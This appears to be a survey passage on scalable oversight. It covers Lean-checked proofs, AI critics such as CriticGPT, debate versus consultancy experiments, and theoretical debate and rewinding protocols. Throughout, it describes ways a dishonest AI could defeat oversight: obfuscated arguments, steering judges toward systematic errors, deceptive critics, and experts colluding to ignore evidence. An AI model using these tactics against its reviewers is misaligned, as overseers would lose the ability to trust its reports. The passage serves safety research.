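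A certified proof may also leave mathematicians without an explanation of why the theorem is true. Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) reported on 25 November that the Riemann proof still lacked a complete human explanation.

### When only part of the work has a formal check

OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts on 6 October 2026, about 45% of them with Lean code. The next day it withdrew three that had no Lean code. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A formal check of that argument could have prevented all three withdrawals.

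The Lean code did not always check a manuscript's main result. Of the 290 theorems with code, about 38 had code that did not state the main theorem. One manuscript contains a claimed full proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed that the code covered everything. In November Xena saw no reason to expect the remaining checks to fail, but nobody had yet done them systematically.

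The same question arose in December, when OpenAI posted six papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), Lean accepted a proof of one counterexample, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. The papers also say that infinitely many counterexamples exist, but checking one does not verify that broader result.

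Formal checking is becoming routine. Taylor (2026) explains in *Lean for the working mathematician* how mathematicians with a subscription to a leading AI model can verify their own papers. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster held back a result on fluid equations in September because its Lean verification had not finished. But Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) warn in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* that a rush to formalise everything could do lasting damage if people do it badly.

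### Work that resists division

In a mathematical proof, if every step follows from the ones before, the conclusion is true. Most other work has no such guarantee. For example, every function in a program can pass its tests even though the overall design is hard to maintain. Christiano and colleagues discuss choosing between two designs for a public transport system. Assistants can estimate costs, waiting times and capacity separately, but someone still has to decide how much each matters. Christiano and colleagues also acknowledge that solving the parts of a problem independently can be much less efficient than considering it as a whole.

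Some faults appear only when parts are combined. The cooling report might calculate its savings on the assumption that the data centre runs at full load, while its installation plan assumes that half the servers are off. Each assumption is reasonable alone, so a reviewer who checks one claim at a time would pass both. Checking every pair among 100 claims would take 4,950 comparisons, and checking every group of three would take another 161,700, so reviewers need some idea of which parts affect each other. Faults of this kind are a particular problem with agents, whose failures often cross the boundaries between components such as memory, planning and tools, as Syed and colleagues note. Assistants that check figures and sources could at least leave an expert more time to look for conflicts between parts.

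It can also be unclear whether a step belongs in the work. Lightman and colleagues let people label a step neutral if it was technically valid but a poor suggestion, which postponed deciding whether to count it as right or wrong. A useless step does no harm in a Lean proof as long as the rest is valid. But an agent could spend a week running experiments correctly on the wrong question, and a checker that looked only for mistakes in each experiment would find nothing wrong. Dividing the work also doesn't guarantee that a reviewer can find a deliberate flaw, because someone may build a dishonest argument so that nobody can locate the faulty step, a problem known as obfuscated arguments.

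## Giving the judge a critic or an opponent

When reviewers do not know which parts of a report to question, a second model can look for faults and flag the passages to check. It can also debate the model that wrote the report while the reviewers follow along. Both methods work only if most of the objections are valid and the reviewers can check them.

### Three ways to review one report

Suppose a reviewer is deciding whether to approve the cooling report and hasn't noticed that two of its assumptions conflict. The savings estimate assumes full load, but the installation plan assumes half the servers are off.

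In the answer-and-critique setup, a critic reads the report and points out that the two assumptions conflict. The reviewer checks the two passages, confirms the conflict, and sends the report back. The critic comments once, and the model that wrote the report does not reply.

In consultancy, one model argues that the report is sound and may answer the reviewer's questions. It can explain the savings calculation clearly without mentioning the installation plan. Researchers use consultancy as a stand-in for ordinary RLHF, where nobody argues against the model's answer.

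In a debate with rebuttals, one model defends the report, another attacks it, and each responds to the other. The defender might reply that the servers will be off for only two weeks, which barely affects a year's savings. The critic might answer that the plan gives no date for turning them back on, which the reviewer can confirm by reading it. Advocates of debate hope that refuting a lie is easier than telling one convincingly. But a persuasive defender might talk the reviewer out of a sound objection.

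### Critics for human reviewers

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained models at OpenAI to criticise short summaries of stories and articles. People found about 50% more flaws in the summaries when they could see the models' critiques. The critiques also helped reviewers find the intended flaw 50% more often in summaries that people had written to be misleading.

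These models had to produce a critique even when a summary was perfect, so the researchers also trained them to predict whether a summary had any flaws and whether a given critique was valid. Comparing these abilities suggested that even large models could sometimes tell that a summary was flawed but not say what was wrong with it, so a critic's failure to name a fault is weak evidence that there isn't one.

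McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, applied the idea to code. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and to describe each one. The contractors had a model look for each bug three times and were asked to keep only bugs it missed at least once. The same contractors then rated critiques of the altered code, and the researchers used the ratings to train a critic called CriticGPT with RLHF.

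CriticGPT caught many more of the planted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code without help, although they had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each example. Ordinary ChatGPT also outperformed the contractors. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred the models' critiques to human ones 63% of the time. CriticGPT found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated flawless.

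But the critics also invented bugs. Longer critiques caught more real problems but contained more false or trivial ones, so the researchers had to choose a balance between the two. When contractors worked with CriticGPT, they started from its comments, often deleted some, and occasionally added their own. These teams caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and invented fewer. The contractors could run the code, so they could test an objection instead of just deciding whether it sounded right.

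### Why early debate results conflicted

Early experiments on debate mostly used reading comprehension. The debaters had read a story of several thousand words that the judge had not read. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael describes one such experiment, which recruited half of New York University's debate team. The debaters could show the judge verified quotations from the story. Judges were significantly more accurate after a debate than after consultancy, and their confidence was a better guide to whether they were right.

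In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found a similar advantage with models as debaters. Judges also became more accurate as debaters got better at winning, whereas they became less accurate as consultants got more persuasive. But Michael points out that the model acting as judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time. The consultant argued for the wrong answer in half the cases, so a judge that believed it that often whatever it argued would be right only 50% of the time. Almost any procedure that made such a judge more sceptical would look good by comparison.

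*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) added tasks in mathematics, coding and logic, where the judge could see the whole problem but was a weaker model than the debaters. Debate still beat consultancy when the consultant's side was chosen at random, but it did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

The main difference is whether the judge lacks evidence or the ability to solve the problem. A debater can supply evidence by quoting the story to a judge who has not read it. But a judge who can see the whole problem and still cannot solve it has to work out which argument is right, and two conflicting arguments may be as hard to assess as the original question. A debate could still help a reviewer with no time to read a long report find the relevant passages. The reading experiments are much weaker evidence that it would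 help a reviewer who had read the report but could not follow it.

### When a critic helps a weaker judge

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied this harder case. One model, the proposer, solved a problem, and a critic (the same model in a different role) said whether it agreed. Both then argued their positions before a weaker judge, which decided whether the solution was correct. In consultancy, the proposer defended its solution without a critic. The model never had to argue for an answer it thought was wrong in either role, which made consultancy a fairer baseline than in many earlier studies.

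The problems were 976 programming tasks from CodeContests+ and 120 visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. Hidden tests or an exact answer supplied the ground truth. The study measured the judge's performance with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. The F1 score for each class combines precision and recall, and macro-F1 is the average of the two scores:

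F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If 75% of solutions are correct and a judge accepts all of them, its accuracy is 75%. Its F1 is 0.86 for correct solutions but 0 for incorrect ones, so its macro-F1 is only 0.43.

The table shows how many more points of macro-F1 each judge scored with debate than with consultancy (14 points is 0.14). The last two columns show how often the judge had done its own checking when it reached a correct verdict.

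| Debaters | Judge | Task | Gain from debate | Checked, consultancy | Checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

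The first three gains are statistically significant, and the last two results are indistinguishable from zero. Most of the improvement came from judges rejecting more wrong solutions. With Gemini, for example, the judge accepted a wrong solution in 8.3% of all cases, down from 18.3%. None of the three successful judges rejected more correct solutions after a debate than after consultancy.

Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps under two conditions. The critic must be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than a judge that sees only the solution, and the judge must check what the critic says. In the larger Qwen pairing, the critic's verdicts had a macro-F1 of about 0.86, compared with 0.66 for the judge alone. The judge scored 0.85 when given the critic's opening argument. In the two pairings where debate failed, the critic was at best slightly better than the judge.

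Two transcripts show the difference it makes when a judge checks the critic's claims. In one, a program accepted impossibly small totals, and the larger Qwen judge had approved it after rerunning the sample inputs. When the critic gave a formula for the smallest possible total, the judge derived the formula itself and built a new test, which the program failed. In the other, the critic correctly pointed out that a program gave the wrong output when the input was zero. The gpt-oss judge wrongly claimed that the code had a special case for zero and approved the program with 99% confidence.

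This explanation is tentative because it rests on only five pairings. Both conditions held in three pairings and failed in the other two, so the experiment cannot show how much each matters. The successful pairings were also the most capable, which could explain both. The checking rates come from Claude Opus's labels, which no person had verified.

Debate's gain over consultancy also depends on the baseline. For the larger Qwen pairing, the gain fell from 14.0 points to 7.3 when the researchers simplified the judge's instructions, and to 3.3 when they used the 122B model as the judge with the original instructions. With both changes it was 1.9, which could be due to chance. Debate scored between 0.83 and 0.85 throughout, while consultancy rose from 0.69 to 0.82. A company with a weak judge should therefore try better instructions or a stronger judge before paying for debates.

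Rebuttals added nothing measurable to the judge's performance. In the three successful pairings, the judge gave the same verdict with and without them in 94% to 99% of cases. A single critique also costs less than a full debate. For the larger Qwen pairing, obtaining and judging a critique cost about 2 cents per problem, compared with 6 cents for a debate. These results cover only verdicts on finished answers. Rebuttals might still be useful in training, which the study did not test.

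In the three successful pairings, the judge's score after reading the critique was within three points of the critic's own. If the critic is trustworthy, the company could use the critic's verdict directly. A separate judge is most valuable when the critic might be mistaken or dishonest. But the instructions in this study rewarded critics for accuracy, so the study does not show how well a weak judge would resist a deceptive critic.

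Even these critics sometimes objected to correct solutions, in 1% to 2% of the logic puzzles and 3% to 11% of the programming tasks. In one case, a critic traced a correct program by hand, left out a step that reduced a counter, and reported a bug. When the proposer pointed out the missing step, the critic repeated the same trace. A judge that can run the program can check it directly instead of deciding which side sounds more convincing.

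Critics can also exploit mistakes in the ground truth. In an earlier experiment by Elasky and Nakasako on the programming benchmark BigCodeBench, debate appeared to make judges accept far more wrong answers. They traced this to faults in the benchmark. One task asked for a series of dates that included both the first and last day. For 1 to 10 January that means ten dates, but the task's test required nine. The judge approved programs that followed the instructions, but the test marked them wrong. An automated review found at least one possible problem in 646 of the 1,140 tasks.

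### Debate before human judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026, accepted at NeurIPS) studied whether debate can correct mistaken beliefs. It analysed decisions from 507 people in five experiments. Each person chose between a true and a false statement about a scientific or technological development, read a debate or questioned a consultant, and then chose again. Claude Opus 4.5 played the debaters and the consultant, arguing for assigned positions.

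In the main debate experiment, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Of the 92 participants, 19 changed from the wrong answer to the right one and four did the opposite. In the consultancy experiment, where 80 people heard only one side, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference of two people. But their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, a larger increase than after debate.

Accuracy started low in the debate experiment partly because of its design. The researchers built the questions around general misconceptions and balanced the sample so that about half the participants held one. For example, someone who believes that nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft is likely to reject a statement that the United States restricted an existing market for supersonic flights. Participants with such misconceptions started at 20% accuracy, well below chance.

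If all 92 participants had abandoned their beliefs and guessed, their accuracy would have risen to about 50%, roughly half the reported gain. With a sample this small, the final 57.6% is compatible with a true accuracy from about 47% to 67%. The experiment is therefore good evidence that debate corrected more answers than it made wrong, but weak evidence that people judge better than chance after a debate. Participants who began with a misconception were still right only 44% of the time after the debate.

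The design is useful because real reviewers have misconceptions too. But the questions required unfamiliar facts, not long chains of reasoning, and no subject experts had checked the statements. A debate may correct a reviewer's false belief that cooling systems never save money, but the study provides little evidence about whether debate helps a reviewer who cannot follow the engineering.

People's confidence after a debate did help identify reliable verdicts. In two of the experiments combined, participants were right 61% of the time overall and 75% of the time when their confidence was at least 85, though only 28% of judgments met that threshold. A company could accept the high-confidence verdicts and send the rest to an expert, but it would need to set the threshold using its own reviewers and procedure, since consultancy raised confidence without improving accuracy.

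Results for model judges were mixed. Without any induced belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4% after debate, and three other leading models showed no significant change. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which could be due to chance, and the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The larger models already answered most questions correctly before debate, so they had less room to improve than the human judges.

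To make the comparison closer, Carro and colleagues instructed models to hold either the true or the false general belief. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 50% to 60% but left Claude Sonnet 4's almost unchanged. A model told to adopt a false belief may keep defending it because it was instructed to, so it imitates a mistaken person imperfectly. The paper's title is too broad, since debate significantly helped some of the models.

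### Groups of judges

Carro and colleagues also took people who had read the same debate in three experiments and sorted them afterwards into 72 groups of three. After the debate, accuracy rose from 43.1% to 62.5% under majority voting and from 45.8% to 65.3% when votes were weighted by confidence. Individuals in those experiments had averaged between 54% and 63% after the debate, so much of the groups' improvement came from the debate, and voting may have added only a little.

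Group discussion after the debate barely changed people's accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their confidence continued to rise. It is therefore better to collect reviewers' verdicts before they talk to each other.

Groups of identical models had a similar problem. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. In discussions without this requirement, copies in the minority gave up a right answer 26% of the time and corrected a wrong one 18% of the time. Increasing the group from three judges to seven brought no significant improvement.

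Mixed groups of seven judges, drawn from different models, did better, with discussion raising their accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. These judges also had different demographic personas in their instructions, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of model and persona. But the result fits the earlier evidence that another judge adds little when it makes the same mistakes.

### Cooperation instead of debate

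Models can also work with people to find the answer. In their sandwiching experiment, Bowman and colleagues tested a simple form of this cooperation by letting people question an unreliable assistant. The teams of contractors and CriticGPT were another form. In both cases, the person could discard the model's mistakes.

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), two expert models tried to resolve their disagreements before a weaker model judged the result. The experts first answered a question independently. If they disagreed, they looked for the crux, the premise or step that caused the disagreement. Each could then keep its answer or adopt the other's, for up to five turns. With the cooling report, two models that disagreed about the savings might find that one had assumed full load and the other half load, then look up the correct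 figure.

The researchers used 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which exactly one of the two experts was initially right. The table shows average accuracy across two pairs of experts, two weak judges and three benchmarks.

| Procedure | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate with fixed positions | 49.2% |
| Both experts argue separately | 57.0% |
| Experts resolve their disagreement | 62.1% |
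| Stronger expert's first answer, without a judge | 64.6% |

Cooperation beat debate in 10 of 12 comparisons, but always taking the stronger expert's first answer would have done slightly better on average. The judge contributed very little. The experts agreed in at least 96% of cases, and the judge accepted what they agreed on at least 99.5% of the time.

Whether cooperation helped depended on which experts were paired. GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking scored 67.6% together, compared with 64.9% for Kimi alone. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 56.5% together, compared with 64.4% for Claude alone. In that second pair, GPT-4o often changed its answer, and the two sometimes agreed on a wrong one. Jiang and colleagues call this an agreement trap. It is particularly dangerous with a weak judge, because the experts no longer show the disagreement that might have prompted further checks.

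The method also assumes that the experts are honest. If both wanted the cooling report approved, they could agree to ignore the installation plan. Even with honest experts, its advantage over debate disappeared when the judge was stronger, apparently because stronger judges could learn more from the opposing arguments. A company using this method should at least keep the experts' original answers, so that people can review cases where one of them changed its answer.

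### A test before adopting a critic

Elasky and colleagues recommend measuring a critic's advantage on a small labelled sample of the intended work before using debate. The company could take 100 good and 100 bad reports whose correct verdicts it already knows, and compare the judge alone, the critic's own verdict, and the judge with the critique. Suppose it gets these results:

| Procedure | Bad reports caught | Good reports flagged |
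|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 60 of 100 | 5 of 100 |
| Critic's own verdict | 85 of 100 | 15 of 100 |
| Judge with the critique | 80 of 100 | 8 of 100 |

If 1,000 of the company's 10,000 reports are bad, adding the critic would catch 200 more of them and raise 270 more false alarms. Using the critic's verdict without the judge would catch another 50 but raise 630 more false alarms, so in this example the judge is worth keeping. The company should also try a stronger judge without a critic, since that may achieve much of the same improvement.

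Next, the company can test whether the judge checks objections or simply accepts them. It can take good reports that the judge approved on its own and add a plausible but false objection to each, such as a claim that a figure differs from the meter readings. It can also add true objections to bad reports that the judge wrongly approved. A judge that checks objections will reject the bad reports and still approve the good ones. If it rejects both kinds, it needs a way to check objections, such as access to the original readings, or a person has to check them instead.

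## What debate can guarantee in theory

Experiments can show that debate helped particular judges with particular questions. Theorists want a proof that an honest debater can always win, however clever the opponent's lies. Several such proofs exist, but each holds only if the argument, the debaters and the judge meet certain conditions.

### Narrowing a dispute to one step

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed that two models argue until they disagree about something small enough for a judge to check. Suppose one model, the defender, claims that 1,024 meter readings add up to 51,300. The true total is 51,200, and the other model, the challenger, objects. The judge has no time to add up the readings, so the defender must state the sum of each half. It gives 25,700 and 25,600, and the judge confirms that these add up to 51,300. Since the total is wrong, at least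 one of the two sums must be wrong. The challenger disputes the first half, and the defender splits that half in the same way.

After ten halvings, the defender is claiming that a single reading is 150. The judge looks at the meter record and sees 50, so the challenger wins. The judge has done ten small additions and looked at one reading. If the defender had told the truth, every half would have been right, and the challenger could not have won whichever half it picked. A million readings would take 20 halvings.

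The judge never sees most of the argument. Checking one path through it is enough because the challenger is rewarded for winning and will choose the weakest point it can find. If that point is sound, the judge has some reason to trust the rest.

Irving and colleagues apply the same procedure to counting prime numbers. To check the count up to 2¹⁰⁰, the judge would need 100 additions and one test of whether a number is prime. The best method they cite for finding the count directly would take about 2⁵⁰ steps, or a million billion. The judge avoids that computation, but the debaters still have to know the answer.

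### The comparison with PSPACE

Complexity theory sorts problems by how much time or memory a computer needs as they get larger. A requirement is polynomial if it grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A judge limited to polynomial time can solve the problems in a class called P without help. If a model supplies solutions for the judge to check, the judge can handle the class NP. An objection from a second model takes the judge a level further. For a question q, the defender's claim x should win only if it survives every possible objection y:

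There is an x such that, for every y, the judge accepts (q, x, y)

Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with polynomial memory and no limit on time. Irving and colleagues proved that each of these problems has a polynomial-time judge with whom optimal play gives the right answer.

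Optimal play means neither debater ever misses a winning move, which may take unlimited computation. The judge must also correctly assess the small step at the end of the debate. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and do not expect practical systems to solve everything in PSPACE. They leave open whether debaters who play well but not perfectly would still be honest.

"AI Safety via Debate" tested debate in a setting simple enough for near-optimal play. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. With random pixels, it named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. In the debate, two players, one arguing for the right digit and one for a wrong digit, took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. The honest player won 88.9% of the time. When the liar did not have to name a digit in advance, the honest player's win rate fell to 74.4%.

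The players were search programs with full access to the judge, and although they could not fake pixels, the liar still found the judge's weaknesses. When the judge saw random pixels, its mistakes were spread fairly widely across the digits, but in debates the successful lies were concentrated on 8 and 9. The players could not reveal black pixels, so the honest player could not show that part of an 8 was missing.

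### Flaws that nobody can find

The dispute over the meter readings works because the challenger can tell which half is wrong. In an obfuscated argument, both debaters may know there is a flaw, but neither can find it.

The standard example is a large number made by multiplying two secret primes. The Miller–Rabin test quickly shows that the number is not prime, without revealing its factors. A dishonest defender can still claim that it is prime, divide all the smaller numbers into ranges, and say that none of the ranges contains a factor. The challenger knows this is false, but to pick the right range it would have to find a factor, and no one knows an efficient way to do that. If it guesses, the debate will almost certainly end at a number that isn't a factor, and the judge will side with the defender.

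The judge can't let the challenger win just by saying that there must be a flaw somewhere, because a dishonest challenger could say the same about any long, sound argument. The researcher Beth Barnes, who described this problem with Christiano in 2020, ran into it in experiments with human debaters.

### Writing the whole argument out

One reply is to require the defender to write out every step in a form a person could check. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) analyses this approach. The challenger reads the full argument and points to one mistaken step, and the judge checks only that step. The defender cannot use the trick with the secret primes, because writing out a check of every possible factor would take far too long.

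"Doubly efficient" means that neither the honest debater nor the judge needs much computation. If the full argument has T steps, the honest debater's work grows roughly in proportion to T × log T, and the number of human judgements stays constant. The guarantee holds even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power.

That version assumes that people always give the same answer to the same question. A second version allows for disagreement. Suppose a model reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and has to exclude studies with clear methodological flaws. The defender excludes one study and predicts that three quarters of people would call it flawed. If the challenger objects, the judge asks human raters. The defender wins if the share who call the study flawed is close enough to three quarters.

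When human judgements are uncertain, small errors can add up over a long argument. The second theorem therefore assumes a limit, K, on this effect. If the probability of each human answer changes by at most one percentage point, the probability of the final result may change by at most about K points. The number of human judgements grows with K² but still does not depend on T.

A constant number can still be very large. When K is 1, the judge in the printed protocol collects roughly 20 million verdicts on the disputed step, because it compares the defender's prediction with the raters' answers to within 1/600. A version of the proof checked in Lean uses different constants, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues say to trust those over the printed ones. The theorem shows how the amount of judging grows, but it doesn't establish how many raters would be needed in practice.

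The approach also requires debaters that can predict human judgements very accurately and an argument that people could in principle check from beginning to end. For a large code change, the defender would have to document how and why every piece works.

### Putting probabilities on the parts

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a form of debate intended to avoid obfuscated arguments. The defender, called the prover, divides its claim into parts. The challenger, called the estimator, estimates how likely each part is to be true, but doesn't have to find the false part. The prover then picks an estimate and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that part. At the end, a person judges a small claim directly.

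Suppose the prover divides a false claim into ten parts, exactly one of which is false, and neither model can identify it. The estimator can output that exactly one part is false and that each has a 90% chance of being true. If the prover picks a part at random, that part is probably true, so the estimate is off by only ten percentage points. The prover is rewarded only for correctly identifying the direction of an error, and the reward depends on the error's size, so it receives very little for an obfuscated argument.

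An honest prover must earn more than this. Suppose the prover is honest and the estimator lies about the main claim. A person gives the last verdict, so the estimates must return to the truth at some point. Because the rewards grow each round, the prover's reward at that point outweighs its earlier losses.

The argument must be stable for this to work. A number ρ (rho) measures its stability. If each part's answer has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong. In one example, two thirds of studies find that a drug works, and flaws in a quarter of those favourable studies would reverse the majority. If a random quarter were flawed, each favourable study would have a 25% chance of being wrong and the conclusion would certainly change, so ρ is 4. In a proof with 100 steps that must all be right, one false step in an unknown place means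 each step has a 1% chance of being wrong but the proof certainly fails, so ρ is 100.

For an argument divided through d levels, the main theorem has two parts:

- If the prover can answer every part correctly and the argument is stable, an honest prover can expect a reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever the estimator does.
- For any prover, there is an estimator that limits the prover's average reward to 1/ρ^(d+1) times the share of questions it answers correctly, plus a small margin.

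The second part holds even if the prover's arguments are unstable or obfuscated, and the estimator needs computing power comparable to the prover's. A developer could therefore tell from the prover's average reward whether training had worked. If the debaters reach an equilibrium, where neither can do noticeably better by changing its strategy, and the theorem's conditions almost always hold, the prover is right with probability greater than 1 − 5ε, where ε is an error level the developer chooses. A smaller ε takes more computation.

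The computing power is "comparable" only if some large factors are ignored. The estimator's work includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of parts at each level. That factor is 64 for two parts and about a billion for ten. The work also increases with ρ, so the protocol saves nothing for a proof in which every step must hold.

An earlier version of the theorem defined stability in a way that made the main result wrong. A revision in July 2026 fixed the error.

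Commenting on the original version beneath *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), Barnes praised the mathematics but argued that the protocol did not solve her original examples. Some sound arguments are long and unstable, but debaters could quickly find a flaw in them if there were one. Barnes wanted a way to accept these arguments while rejecting obfuscated ones, whereas this protocol rejects both. Irving agreed that the result should not greatly change anyone's view of how serious obfuscation is. The protocol removes the incentive to lie, but how many honest arguments it would reject depends on how often real questions have stable arguments, which nobody has measured.

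### How much the judge has to read

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculated what they call debate query complexity, the fewest bits of the question and debate that a judge must read to reach the right verdict. In the dispute over the meter readings, the defender could write out all 1,023 additions at once. The challenger would then use ten bits to give the position of a wrong one, and the judge would check only that addition.

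More generally, suppose a circuit of s simple logic gates could compute the answer. The defender writes down the output of every gate and the challenger points to a wrong one. The judge reads that position, the gate's output and its two inputs:

Bits read ≤ log₂(s) + 3

A question that depends on every bit of a million-bit input needs at least around 20 queries. The paper gives this as the figure for any problem with an input of that size, however hard, but the formula would give 43 if the circuit had a trillion gates. That is still very little to read, and any problem that debate can settle efficiently needs only a number of queries proportional to the logarithm of the input's size. Letting the judge choose at random what to read hardly helps.

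These results assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that at least one of them argues honestly. In the trillion-gate example, the defender would have to write a trillion entries, and the challenger would have to find the wrong one. The theorem therefore limits the judge's work but does not solve the problem of obfuscated arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list tests with real language models as an open problem.

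### Questioning one model without trusting it

If both models want the cooling report approved, the challenger can raise no objection. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) therefore presents a protocol with a single model that may be dishonest. The protocol relies on whoever runs the model being able to save its state and return to it later.

The model first answers every small question that would need human judgement and records how its conclusion follows from those answers. The checking program then asks about a few randomly chosen entries in the record. Before each question, it resets the model to its state just after finishing the record, so the model has no memory of the other questions and can't adjust one answer to fit another. The record is encoded so that a false one is likely to fail these spot checks.

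The program then compares a random sample of the model's answers with real human judgements. This works only if the conclusion is robust, meaning that it would stay the same if a small share of the answers were wrong. If that share is 5%, a false conclusion requires more than 5% of the answers to be wrong, and a random sample of 59 then has at least a 95% chance of including a wrong answer.

Guan and colleagues prove that a dishonest model passes the check with probability at most one third, however much computing power it has. Repeating the procedure lowers that probability. The number of human judgements needed depends mainly on how robust the conclusion is, not on the length of the argument. Earlier work by Chen, Kalai and Xi also avoided relying on an honest model but required much more work from the checker.

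The guarantee fails if the model can store information that the checker does not rewind. Preventing this is possible for a model that answers questions in isolation, but it would be much harder for agents like those in the Hugging Face investigation, which wrote to a shared message board.

Guan and colleagues ran the protocol with an image classifier in place of human judgement. The protocol needed a median of about 76 queries, even when the full computation used 67 million, and had less than one chance in a trillion of accepting a false result. Such a strong guarantee from so few queries implies that the test cases were very robust, and about 30% of the answers would have to be wrong before the result changed. Checking was faster than doing the whole computation only when that computation used more than about seven million queries. The experiment measured how much work checking takes, but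 did not test whether a language model could produce a record of a technical report that could be checked this way.

Rewinding, prover-estimator debate and the version of doubly-efficient debate with uncertain judgements all work best when no single judgement matters much. An estimate based on thousands of meter readings may meet this condition. But the savings estimated in the cooling report also depend on whether the servers will be running. One wrong answer about that could reverse the recommendation, so an expert should check such facts directly.

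### When the judge makes mistakes

Even a judge that rarely errs can be unreliable in a debate, because a dishonest debater can steer the argument towards the judge's errors. Suppose the judge reads 1,023 of the 1,024 meter readings correctly but misreads the other, a smudged 170, as 110. The defender can give a total that is 60 too low and claim that the smudged reading is 110. The challenger correctly follows the error through all ten halvings to that reading, but the judge sides with the defender because it also reads the number as 110.

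The UK AI Security Institute post *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* calls systematic human errors a weak point of debate and discusses ways to limit the damage. According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris and others (2026) showed that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and proposed diverse juries as a possible remedy. They argued that a jury has to be reliable on the worst claims a dishonest debater could steer it to, not just on average.

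If each juror is right 80% of the time and the jurors make mistakes independently, a majority of seven is right 97% of the time. But on a question where 80% of people share a misconception, each juror has only a 20% chance of being right, and the majority is right 3% of the time. A dishonest debater would look for questions like this. In tests by Carro and colleagues, voting among copies of one model preserved a false belief the copies shared, but the tests used fixed statements, so the debaters could not search for the questions the jury was most likely to get wrong.

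Some small questions may have no agreed answer. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives the example of judging how relevant one experiment is to whether a model is secretly pursuing its own goals. Experts may disagree about this even when they consider it separately from the larger question, and one misjudgement could invalidate any safety assessment that relies on the experiment.

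*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) presents a mathematical analysis that accounts for mistakes by the human reviewer. One model defends a claim, and the reviewer asks it for details and checks them. Each passed check adds evidence for the claim. The reviewer accepts the claim when the evidence reaches a fixed threshold, and rejects it if a check fails or the allowed number of checks runs out.

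The guarantee needs limits on how often a check would pass a false claim and how often the person carries out a check wrongly. Suppose a check misses a false claim half the time, as one standard random test of a matrix multiplication can, and the person makes a mistake in 5% of checks. A false claim then passes each check at most 55% of the time. If a claim must pass six checks, the chance of accepting a false one is below 3%. But a true claim must also pass all six, and the chance that the person makes no mistake is 0.95⁶, or 74%. With 20 checks, a false claim is almost never accepted, but the chance of accepting a true one may be only 36%.

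Smaller checks can help if they are easier to carry out, but using more of them gives a true claim more chances to fail. Zhang and colleagues leave each user to establish the error rates for true and false claims, and did not measure them with people. A company could measure them by planting errors in cases with known answers. The rate for false claims must hold however the model responds, so an average from ordinary cases is not enough. Choosing checks at random can help guarantee this.

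### Assumptions tested so far

A 2020 experiment by Saunders and others, which Zhang and colleagues describe, gives direct evidence that people are not always right about small steps. Each person saw only one step of an argument. People caught some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable.

Model judges also tend to err by accepting wrong solutions more often than by rejecting correct ones. In Elasky and colleagues' study of critics and weaker judges, wrongly accepted solutions made up at least 70% of the judge's errors in 14 of 20 combinations of models and procedures. The debaters were not trained to exploit this tendency, so the results do not measure how much worse it could get with such training.

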